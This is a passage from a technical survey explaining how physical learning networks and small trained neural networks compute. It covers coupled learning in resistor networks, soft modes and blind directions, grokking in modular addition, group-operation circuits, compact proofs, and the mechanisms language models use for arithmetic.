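The effect of one conductance on the error depends on all the others, so no single edge has the information it needs for gradient descent. Stern, Hexner and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Learning in Physical Networks*, proposed a way round this called coupled learning. It repeats three steps:

1. Fix only the inputs and let the network settle. This is the free state.
2. Keep the inputs and hold each output slightly closer to its target than it was. This is the clamped state. (Clamping is part of the training here, whereas Thompson clamped cells to find out which ones mattered.)
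3. Let each edge compare the voltage differences between its own ends in the two states and change its conductance by Δk = γ[(ΔV_free)² − (ΔV_clamped)²], where γ sets the step size.

Suppose one edge connects an input node at 1 volt to the output node, and another connects the output node to a node at 0 volts. Both have a conductance of 1, so the output settles at 0.5 volts. The target is 0.75, and the clamped state holds the output at 0.55. Clamping reduces the voltage difference across the first edge from 0.5 to 0.45, so with γ = 1 its conductance rises by 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475. Clamping also increases the difference across the second edge from 0.5 to 0.55, so its conductance falls by 0.0525. The free output is now 0.525. The conductances stop changing when the free output reaches 0.75, because the free and clamped states are then identical. The first edge then has three times the conductance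 of the second, but many pairs of values have this ratio, such as 1.5 and 0.5, or 3 and 1.

The edges adjust without information about the target, but someone outside the network has to know the target and apply the nudges. In simulations, Stern and colleagues found that the rule gives results very similar to those of gradient descent. Networks of 64 to 2,048 nodes learned to produce chosen outputs, and their errors shrank exponentially. One network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with 95% accuracy on new images, compared with 98% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The same approach works for networks of springs, with each spring's stretch replacing the voltage difference.

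Researchers have also built such networks, including one with 16 nodes and 32 edges described in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025). Each edge is a transistor, and a voltage stored on a capacitor sets its conductance. *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks* (Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) explains that two copies of the network run side by side, one free and one clamped, and circuitry on each edge compares them to adjust the stored voltage. *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (2023) reports that a transistor network of this kind learned XOR and nonlinear regression without a computer.

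In *Metamaterials that learn to change shape*, Du, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2025) built a mechanical version by linking motorised hinges into a chain. A small controller in each hinge measures its angle, exchanges information with its neighbours and updates its stiffness. In each round of training, the researchers bent one hinge of a six-hinge chain, then fastened the others in the shape of a U. After ten rounds, bending that hinge made the whole chain form the U. A chain of 11 hinges learned the letters of "LEARN" one after another, forgetting each letter as it learned the next.

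The hardware is still small. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest transistor network built so far has 32 edges. The paper used detailed circuit simulations to study larger networks, and a simulated network of 1,247 transistors classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy.

High accuracy can come from the readout rather than the physical network. If every edge is an ordinary resistor, each output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, yet one such network appeared to classify iris flowers by species. In *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra (2026) traced its success to the readout, in which an ordinary computer compared the network's outputs with the stored average for each species. The same readout reached 97% when they applied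 it to the raw flower measurements without the network, and 96% when the measurements first passed through the best linear map they could find. The network even appeared to train successfully when they reversed the learning rule so that it increased the error. Their criticism does not apply to the transistor networks, which are nonlinear, or to the test with 0s and 1s, which took the output node with the higher value as the answer.

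### Two minimisations at once

For any given conductances, the voltages in a resistor network settle at values that minimise the power it dissipates. Learning changes the conductances to reduce a cost function. In *Physical networks become what they learn*, Stern, Guzman and colleagues (2025) call this a double optimisation and show that it ties the network's physical response to its task.

Up to a constant factor, the dissipated power is:

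P = ½VᵀHV

V is the list of node voltages. H is a square table with a row and a column for each node, and its entries depend on the wiring and the conductances. If someone feeds currents I into the nodes, the network settles at the voltages that minimise P − IᵀV:

V = H⁻¹I

The eigenvectors of H are voltage patterns called modes. To find the response to a current, we can split the current into components along the modes and divide each component by its mode's eigenvalue. A mode with a small eigenvalue is soft, meaning that even a weak current produces a large response in that pattern.

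In a simple example, four nodes sit at the corners of a square. The top and bottom edges have a conductance of 10, and the left and right edges 0.1. A current of 1 enters at the top left corner and leaves at the bottom left. The output is the voltage difference between the two right-hand corners, which is 4.95. Apart from a uniform shift of all the voltages, which dissipates no power, the softest mode has a voltage of ½ at both top corners and −½ at both bottom ones. Its eigenvalue is 0.2, while those of the other two modes are 20 and 20.2, so the softest mode dominates the response to a random current.

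The effect of an edge's conductance on the output depends on two things: how large a voltage difference the input produces across that edge, and how strongly a disturbance at that edge reaches the output. The softest mode dominates both. Each contributes a factor of Δvᵢ/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of the softest mode and Δvᵢ is the voltage difference across edge i in that mode. Multiplying the two gives:

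gᵢ ∝ (Δvᵢ)²/λ²

Here gᵢ measures how fast the output moves away from its target as the conductance of edge i changes. In the square, Δvᵢ has magnitude 1 for the left and right edges and 0 for the top and bottom edges, so the formula picks out the left and right edges. Direct calculation gives the same result. Raising the conductance of either edge by 1% lowers the output by about 0.5%, while raising that of the top or bottom edge by 1% changes it by only 0.005%.

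Stern and colleagues demonstrated this on a larger simulated network. They trained it so that a voltage difference applied between two input nodes produced an equal difference between two output nodes. After training, the network had two sectors, one at a high and nearly uniform voltage and the other at a low one, separated by a line of low-conductance edges. The softest mode of H had the same two sectors. The cost function was most sensitive to the edges along the line, which also have large voltage differences in the softest mode.

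They also trained 300 networks to produce chosen voltage differences in response to currents. For each network, they compared the actual curvature of the cost, which describes how steeply the cost rises when the conductances change, with the curvature their theory derives from H. The two matched poorly before training and almost exactly once the cost had fallen below a threshold set by the softest mode. Because the calculation uses the inputs and the target as well as H, the test confirms the mathematical link but doesn't show whether somebody could identify an unknown task.

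Stern and colleagues claim that an observer can identify the function a network has acquired without knowing its task, by estimating H from measured responses to random perturbations and finding the softest mode. The method requires inputs weak enough for the response to be proportional to them, and training that has brought the cost close to zero. It is simplest when a single task leaves one mode much softer than the rest. Several tasks can produce several soft modes, and Stern and colleagues leave matching modes to tasks for future work. A network may also have soft modes that come from its wiring rather than from learning, though they expect these to overlap little with the task. Even in a simple case, the mode does not fully describe the task. For example, the softest mode of the square shows that the top and bottom voltages move in opposite directions, but not which side was the input.

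*The Physical Effects of Learning* (Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, explains why training produces soft modes. An untrained network usually responds to a weak input much less than the task requires, so learning has to strengthen the response. The changes affect the softest modes most, making them softer and turning them towards the pattern needed for the task. The argument would not apply to a task that requires a weaker response than the untrained network gives.

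In *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks*, Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu (2025) simulated a network of 1,024 nodes and modified the learning rule so that an edge changed only if its learning signal exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold, fewer edges changed, and those that did lay closer to the low-conductance line. At still higher thresholds, the edges on the line could not change either, and training failed. In a network of 256 nodes with no threshold, learning a second task almost completely erased the first. With a suitable threshold, the two tasks mostly changed different edges, and the combined error was up to 100 times lower.

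### Finding the important edges in harder tasks

A single soft mode is not enough for more complicated tasks. Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, use a quantity called susceptibility, which combines all the modes. For each edge, an observer feeds one unit of current into each node in turn, measures the resulting voltage difference across the edge, and adds up the squares:

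susceptibility of edge i = Σₐ (sᵢₐ)²

Here sᵢₐ is the voltage difference across edge i when the current enters at node a. The measurement does not require knowing which nodes are inputs or outputs. The researchers tested it on simulated networks of 300 nodes, trained for two regression tasks, a three-class classification task, and a task with fixed voltage differences. In all four tasks, the cost tended to be most sensitive to edges with high susceptibility. The correlation is not exact, because an edge's effect on the cost also depends on where the inputs and outputs are.

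The susceptible edges usually conducted worse than their immediate neighbours. On maps of the current, some formed walls that maintained a voltage difference, and others formed corridors that channelled the current. In one regression task, an output had to depend half as strongly on the second input as on the first, although it was about equally far from both. The trained network had a wall between this output and the second input. Guzman and colleagues infer the wall's role from its position and the flow of current around it. This inference is reasonable, but removing the wall would provide stronger evidence.

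They also trained the same network on the same task from four different sets of starting conductances. It learned the task every time, but the final conductances were clearly different. An edge's conductance alone was generally a poor guide to its importance.

If the task is known, an observer can measure each input's contribution directly. Pandey and colleagues did this for their simulated digit classifier by slightly changing the pixel voltages and recording the effect on each digit's score. The top bar and the lower right tail of a 3 raised the score for "3". Ink on the left side lowered it, because an 8 or a 5 has ink there and a 3 does not. The resulting maps show which pixels the circuit responds to, but not how its transistors combine those inputs.

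### What outside measurements leave undetermined

H has a row for every node, so estimating all of it requires measurements at every node, as does estimating susceptibility. In practice an observer may have access to only a few terminals. *Blind directions of physical learning networks* (Nguyen and Vu, 2026) describes what steady voltages and currents at those terminals leave undetermined. A blind direction is a combined change in the conductances that has no effect, to first order, on any such measurement.

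Their smallest case has two terminals, a and b, and one hidden node, x. One edge joins a to b directly, and two more join them through x. All that an observer can measure from outside is the total conductance between a and b:

k_ab + k_ax·k_xb/(k_ax + k_xb)

If k_ab, k_ax and k_xb are 1, 2 and 2, the total conductance between a and b is 1 + 4/4 = 2. If they are 1.5, 1 and 1, the total is also 2, from 1.5 + 1/2. No steady measurement at a and b can distinguish these two networks. Such measurements give only one number for three unknown conductances, so the conductances can vary in two independent directions without changing it.

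Larger networks have more edges as well as more terminals. Nguyen and Vu studied a lattice of 16 nodes and 32 edges in which an observer could reach eight of the nodes. Eight nodes form 28 pairs, and each pair supplies one number, so at least four directions must be blind. The eight nodes they chose left seven blind directions. In a simulation, they then followed one of these in small steps, correcting after each step to keep the response at the terminals the same. After 600 steps, one edge had 15.2 times its original conductance, while the response at the eight nodes had changed by no more than the computer's rounding error.

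Which nodes are accessible matters as well as how many. About three quarters of the 12,870 ways to choose eight nodes from this lattice leave the minimum of four blind directions, but the worst leave ten. More terminals may not help if they all surround the same group of hidden nodes. Suppose three hidden nodes are connected to one another and to each of six terminals, with no direct edges between the terminals. This leaves six blind directions, and adding more terminals connected in the same way removes none of them. Making one of the hidden nodes accessible removes two of the six.

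These counts assume perfect instruments. In the lattice with seven blind directions, the other 25 are measurable in principle, but with a relative precision of 1%, only 13 of them would be distinguishable from noise.

Measuring displacements instead of voltages can remove nearly all the blind directions. In a flat network of springs, each accessible node moves in two dimensions, so a pair of nodes gives four numbers instead of one, while each spring still has only one unknown stiffness. Nguyen and Vu compared the two kinds of measurement on 90 networks, each with a group of hidden nodes connected to at least five accessible ones. With displacement vectors, 88 of the 90 had no blind directions. With voltages, networks with the same wiring had an average of 6.87. Nguyen and Vu have no general proof of this advantage, and it was smaller in less regular networks. In a set based on triangular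 lattices, the median number of blind directions with 12 accessible nodes was 12.5 for displacements and 20.5 for voltages. With 20 accessible nodes, the medians were 8 and 9.

As a partial check on hardware, Nguyen and Vu analysed published recordings of 178 training runs on one self-adjusting transistor circuit, in which four nodes were accessible and 26 of the 32 directions were blind. In an ideal linear network, coupled learning would make no changes along blind directions, because it depends only on what happens at the terminals. In the real circuit, a median of 34% of each change during learning lay along them, compared with about 81% for changes in random directions. The circuit's changes were therefore strongly biased towards directions that affect the terminals, but they did not follow the ideal rule exactly. These figures rely on conductances estimated from the transistors' stored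 voltages.

A task usually constrains the network's internal settings even less than measurements at the terminals could, because it uses only some of the possible responses. Dillavou and colleagues tested a circuit with two adjustable edges. The settings that produce a single desired output form a line, as in the example with a ratio of three to one. The circuit moved quickly to this line, then drifted slowly along it. The drift occurred because small imperfections in the electronics push each edge steadily one way. When the researchers alternated between two tasks, the circuit kept circling near the one setting that solves both, without settling there.

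Blind directions are compatible with the link between soft modes and tasks. The 2025 result identifies the edges that matter when an observer can measure at every node, which leaves no blind directions. Nguyen and Vu count what remains undetermined when some nodes are inaccessible. An important edge can still be undetermined, because changes to other edges can cancel the effect of changing it. In the three-edge network, for example, changing any one conductance alone changes the total, but the total does not determine any of the individual conductances.

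Outside measurements may not even show which edges matter most. A third network, with conductances of 1, 1.25 and 5, also has a total of 2. In it, a small increase in k_ax raises the total 16 times as much as the same increase in k_xb, whereas in the first two networks the two edges matter equally. Interpretations of neural networks can be ambiguous in a similar way, but in these physical networks an observer can calculate how many directions are undetermined and which extra measurement would help. Access to x would determine all three conductances. In the 16-node lattice, access to any one of a particular five of the eight hidden nodes would remove all seven blind directions.

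## Controlled experiments: small trained networks worked out in full

Researchers can inspect every node in a simulated network and, if the task is small enough, try every possible input. Several groups have used this access to try to explain small trained networks completely. Much of this work concerns addition modulo a number p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, as on a 12-hour clock.

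### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so large weights persist only if they keep reducing the loss.

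The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the test questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also in transformers. Some researchers suspected that it was peculiar to transformers, but *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) describes how others soon found it in simpler networks. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, grokking occurred only with weight decay or some similar constraint. With enough training data, the network improved on both sets of questions together.

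### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues inspected the trained weights and concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. For a chosen whole number k, the frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Writing w for 2πk/p, it then combines the two inputs using trigonometric identities:

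cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The wrapping round takes care of itself, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score, which adds up the results for a few frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

If p is prime, each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. The output layer can calculate the score as a weighted sum, because cos(w(a + b − c)) equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed weights.

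Suppose p is 7, a is 3 and b is 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Both | −0.28 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0.40 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the runners-up score 0.62. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the runners-up score 0.40, because the answers that do well at one frequency do badly at the other. Using several frequencies matters more when p is larger. For p = 113, a single frequency gives the runners-up a score of 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The trained network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

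### What each piece of evidence rules out

The lists of numbers the network had learned for its input symbols consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies. Pure memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, because there is no reason to expect a table of memorised answers to be periodic. But the presence of the waves does not show that the network uses them, and one of the six frequencies hardly appeared in later parts of the network.

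The weights that connect the 512 neurons to the output scores depend on only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations. This rules out the possibility that the network starts from waves but calculates the answer in some unrelated form.

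Nanda and colleagues also ablated one frequency at a time from the output scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the waves are necessary and nothing else in the output helps. However, these ablations changed only the final scores, so they tested the form of the result and not the steps that produced it. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by only 3%. But those formulas were flexible enough to fit more than one way of combining a and b.

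To study grokking itself, the researchers tracked two measures during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed.

| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
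| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

At first, the network memorises the training answers without using the key frequencies. It starts to depend on these frequencies long before its test accuracy improves, so it does not suddenly discover the method when accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues attribute the jump to weight decay, which removes the memorised answers because the trigonometric method produces the same answers with smaller weights. The two measures cannot forecast grokking in a new network, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

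### A second algorithm

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies signals from different positions by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with constant attention, which cannot multiply in this way. The network still learned the task, but by a different method. They called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

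The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, exactly opposite. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The formula for the midpoint shows why:

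midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The pair in the second bracket depends only on the sum, while the factor in front can shorten the arrow or reverse it. Absolute values remove the reversal, and two ordinary neurons can supply one, since |x| is the positive part of x plus the positive part of −x. A combination of absolute values then gives approximately:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

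The extra factor is a weakness because when two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. On a clock face, this happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. With a single circle, its accuracy was only 32.8%.

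Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in this network and compared its output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on a − b, as the Clock method predicts. When they gradually varied the strength of attention between these two designs, the results switched fairly abruptly from one pattern to the other. They concluded that small changes to a network can cause it to learn a different algorithm from the same data.

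They also found networks that seemed to fit neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular representations, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did, although all of the networks added correctly. A network can fail this test just because the components being tested mix two frequencies, so failing does not show that the network uses another algorithm.

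### Attempts at a common description

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a description that covers both methods. Their description builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

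A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to a likely set. In the example with p = 7, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 for k = 1, and 1, 3 and 6 for k = 3. Only the right answer, 1, is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with four random frequencies modulo 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. A modulus of a million would need 12 frequencies for the same guarantee. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the input symbols use every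 available frequency, and the researchers do not know why.

A description this general doesn't determine whether a given network multiplies or takes midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, address that question by studying all the neurons with the same frequency together. Earlier work had found that the weighted sum entering a first-layer neuron is close to:

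cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

Here φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If every neuron has φ equal to φ′, the sums for the whole group depend on two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. If the shifts are independent, the sums depend on four numbers, which keep the positions of a and b separate. The Clock representation cannot arise in either case.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two algorithms, one for each. In both, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts were usually close to equal whether attention was constant or learned. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not occur in practice. The four-number version did appear in networks that received the representations of a and b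 side by side instead of added together.

The claims that Nanda and colleagues tested most directly have held up well, including the circles, the small set of frequencies and the importance of those frequencies to the output. Their ablations could not settle how the network combines the angles, and that step is disputed. The 2023 evidence for two separate algorithms was also indirect on this point, because it came mainly from output scores and their gradients. A first explanation can therefore be right about what a network represents but wrong about how it calculates, even if it passes several tests. The newest account also needs checking, because the two 2025 papers come largely from the same group and the comparison of shifts covers only networks with one hidden layer.

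### Two explanations of the same neurons

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric method to any finite group. They proposed that a network represents each element a as a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. The score of an answer c is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is correct because the product is then the identity matrix. In one network trained on S₅, which has several suitable families of matrices, two families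 accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and keeping only those two reduced the loss by 70%. Other training runs used different families.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and gave a different explanation. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a coset, a set of rearrangements such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. If the combined rearrangement belongs to the set, the neuron's inputs cancel. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the set. Together, many neurons can narrow the possibilities to the right answer.

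Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier descriptions of the neurons were correct but incomplete. In one of the families of matrices for S₅, each matrix reorders five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space the same way its rearrangement reorders the five objects. A neuron's input weights give the positions of these arrows along a single line. The weights are therefore combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and constant across a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of weights with both properties must come from such arrows.

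Their account also explains how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of arrows, so this family, with five arrows, needs at least 25 neurons. Another family, whose matrices are the same size, needs at least ten arrows and therefore at least 100 neurons. This difference explains the earlier puzzle of why networks learn the five-arrow family much more often.

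Stander and colleagues supported their coset explanation with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network to which the explanation could not apply, and the effects were in the same direction. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although different results could have counted against it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

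A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps to prove that a network works. Running a small network on every possible input proves its accuracy. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof that still guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

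Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the network copies whatever it attends to. A proof based on this explanation calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights, using the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
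| Check only simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this kind is right on a list of four numbers if it is right on every simpler input that has the same largest and last numbers and uses only numbers from that list. A simpler input still has four numbers, but at most three of them are different, which are the largest, the last and one other. The shortest proofs also avoid many of these checks by replacing detailed calculations with approximations such as "larger numbers receive more attention". Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee a higher accuracy when this approximation matched a network's weights more closely, so the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is.

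The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four matrices that determine attention. Each approximation was good, but the worst possible combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. This could be a serious problem for networks with many layers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations of mechanisms, since they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Wu and colleagues used them to compare the accounts of S₅. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry of the arrows, one calculation gives the right answer's lead in this network for all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones, and counts a pair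 as proved if the lead is larger than that difference.

The researchers applied the method to 100 trained networks. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of arrows. The failed proofs thus revealed networks that the researchers did not yet understand, even though all 100 had the properties that the two earlier groups described. Proofs based on the coset explanation alone guaranteed nothing for any network. That doesn't show the coset explanation is false, because the proofs may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

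### Fixed points in recurrent networks

At each step, a recurrent network replaces its state h, the list of its activations, with F(h, x), where x is the new input and F is the update rule. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed studying such networks through their fixed points, the states that F leaves unchanged while the input stays constant.

A network with one neuron is enough to show the idea. Let its update be:

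h ← tanh(2h + x)

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. When the input x is 0, the fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Near 0, each update roughly doubles the distance from the fixed point, so the state moves away. Near 0.96 or −0.96, each update reduces the distance to about a sixth, so the state returns after a small disturbance. The network can therefore store one bit. If the state is −0.96 and the input is 3 for one step, the state jumps to about 0.80 and then settles at 0.96.

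For a network with hundreds of neurons, a computer searches for states that minimise:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The search starts from many states that the network visits while performing its task. A state where q is zero is a fixed point. If q is small but not zero, the state changes slowly, which may be enough for a short-term memory. Near each fixed point, the researcher approximates F by a matrix. Disturbances shrink along the matrix's eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 and grow along those whose eigenvalues have magnitude above 1.

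Sussillo and Barak applied this to a network trained to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs. Other fixed points lay between them, stable in most directions but unstable in a few, and these guided the state from one memory to another. The method can reduce a large network to a short list of memories and transitions. It is less informative about a network that computes while its state is changing rapidly, far from any fixed point.

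### From network to program

If a network moves among a limited number of distinct states, a table of those states and the transitions between them describes it completely. Such a description is a finite-state machine. Barez and colleagues trace attempts to extract these machines from recurrent networks back to the early 1990s. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process and added a step that turns the machine into Python code. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

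1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes on examples of a task, and look for the smallest one that makes no errors.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Group its states into clusters, and label the clusters with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the transitions and outputs.

The third step relies on regular spacing. If a network's states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5, so the states can stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

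For a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, MIPS found four clusters, which correspond to two bits. The resulting program contains these two rules, where s and t are the current digits and "carry" is the bit carried over from the previous position:

new digit = s XOR t XOR carry

new carry = 1 if s + t + carry > 1, otherwise 0

This is the standard method of adding with carries, although the network had seen only examples of sums. Michaud and colleagues then used formal verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test set. The proof does not guarantee that the network itself would stay accurate on much longer numbers, where small errors in its state could build up.

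The rewriting in step 2 can make an extracted program much easier to read. For a task that required the sum of the last five numbers, the program extracted without rewriting contained unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. With rewriting, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs solve the task, so an extracted program can behave correctly without being a useful explanation.

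MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that received examples of each task and wrote code directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but the comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. The researchers excluded tasks that their networks failed to learn, so in all 30 failures, MIPS was given a working network but could not extract a correct program from it. Sometimes noise blurred the clusters and put a few wrong entries in the transition table. Other networks, including those trained to find the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuously varying quantities, which do not form clusters. MIPS extracted a program for keeping a running total modulo 3, but not for any modulus from 4 to 8.

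## Comparisons of learned and engineered solutions to the same task

The recurrent network that added binary numbers had learned to carry digits, as people do at school. Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers examining their internals have mostly found methods other than carrying.

### How language models add

In the method taught at school, we add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The same steps work for numbers of any length, and each carry is a whole number that anyone can check. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and in many models a number such as 36 is a single token. Such a model receives 36 as one symbol and has to produce 95 as another, so its input doesn't show that 36 consists of a 3 and a 6.

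In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching to find the attention heads and layers that matter for arithmetic in the open-weight models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, keeping only those parts and fixing everything else at its average activation preserved 96% of the network's performance, measured by the score it gives the correct answer. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

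Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by 5. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead of the other answers. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". For each operation, an automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one of these heuristics.

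They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems that the rule covers, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Much of the accuracy survived because several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules all applied to the problem reduced accuracy to almost zero. More rule neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that it makes mistakes when too few rules apply. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

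Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. Much of a model's representation of a number a could be built from these ingredients:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

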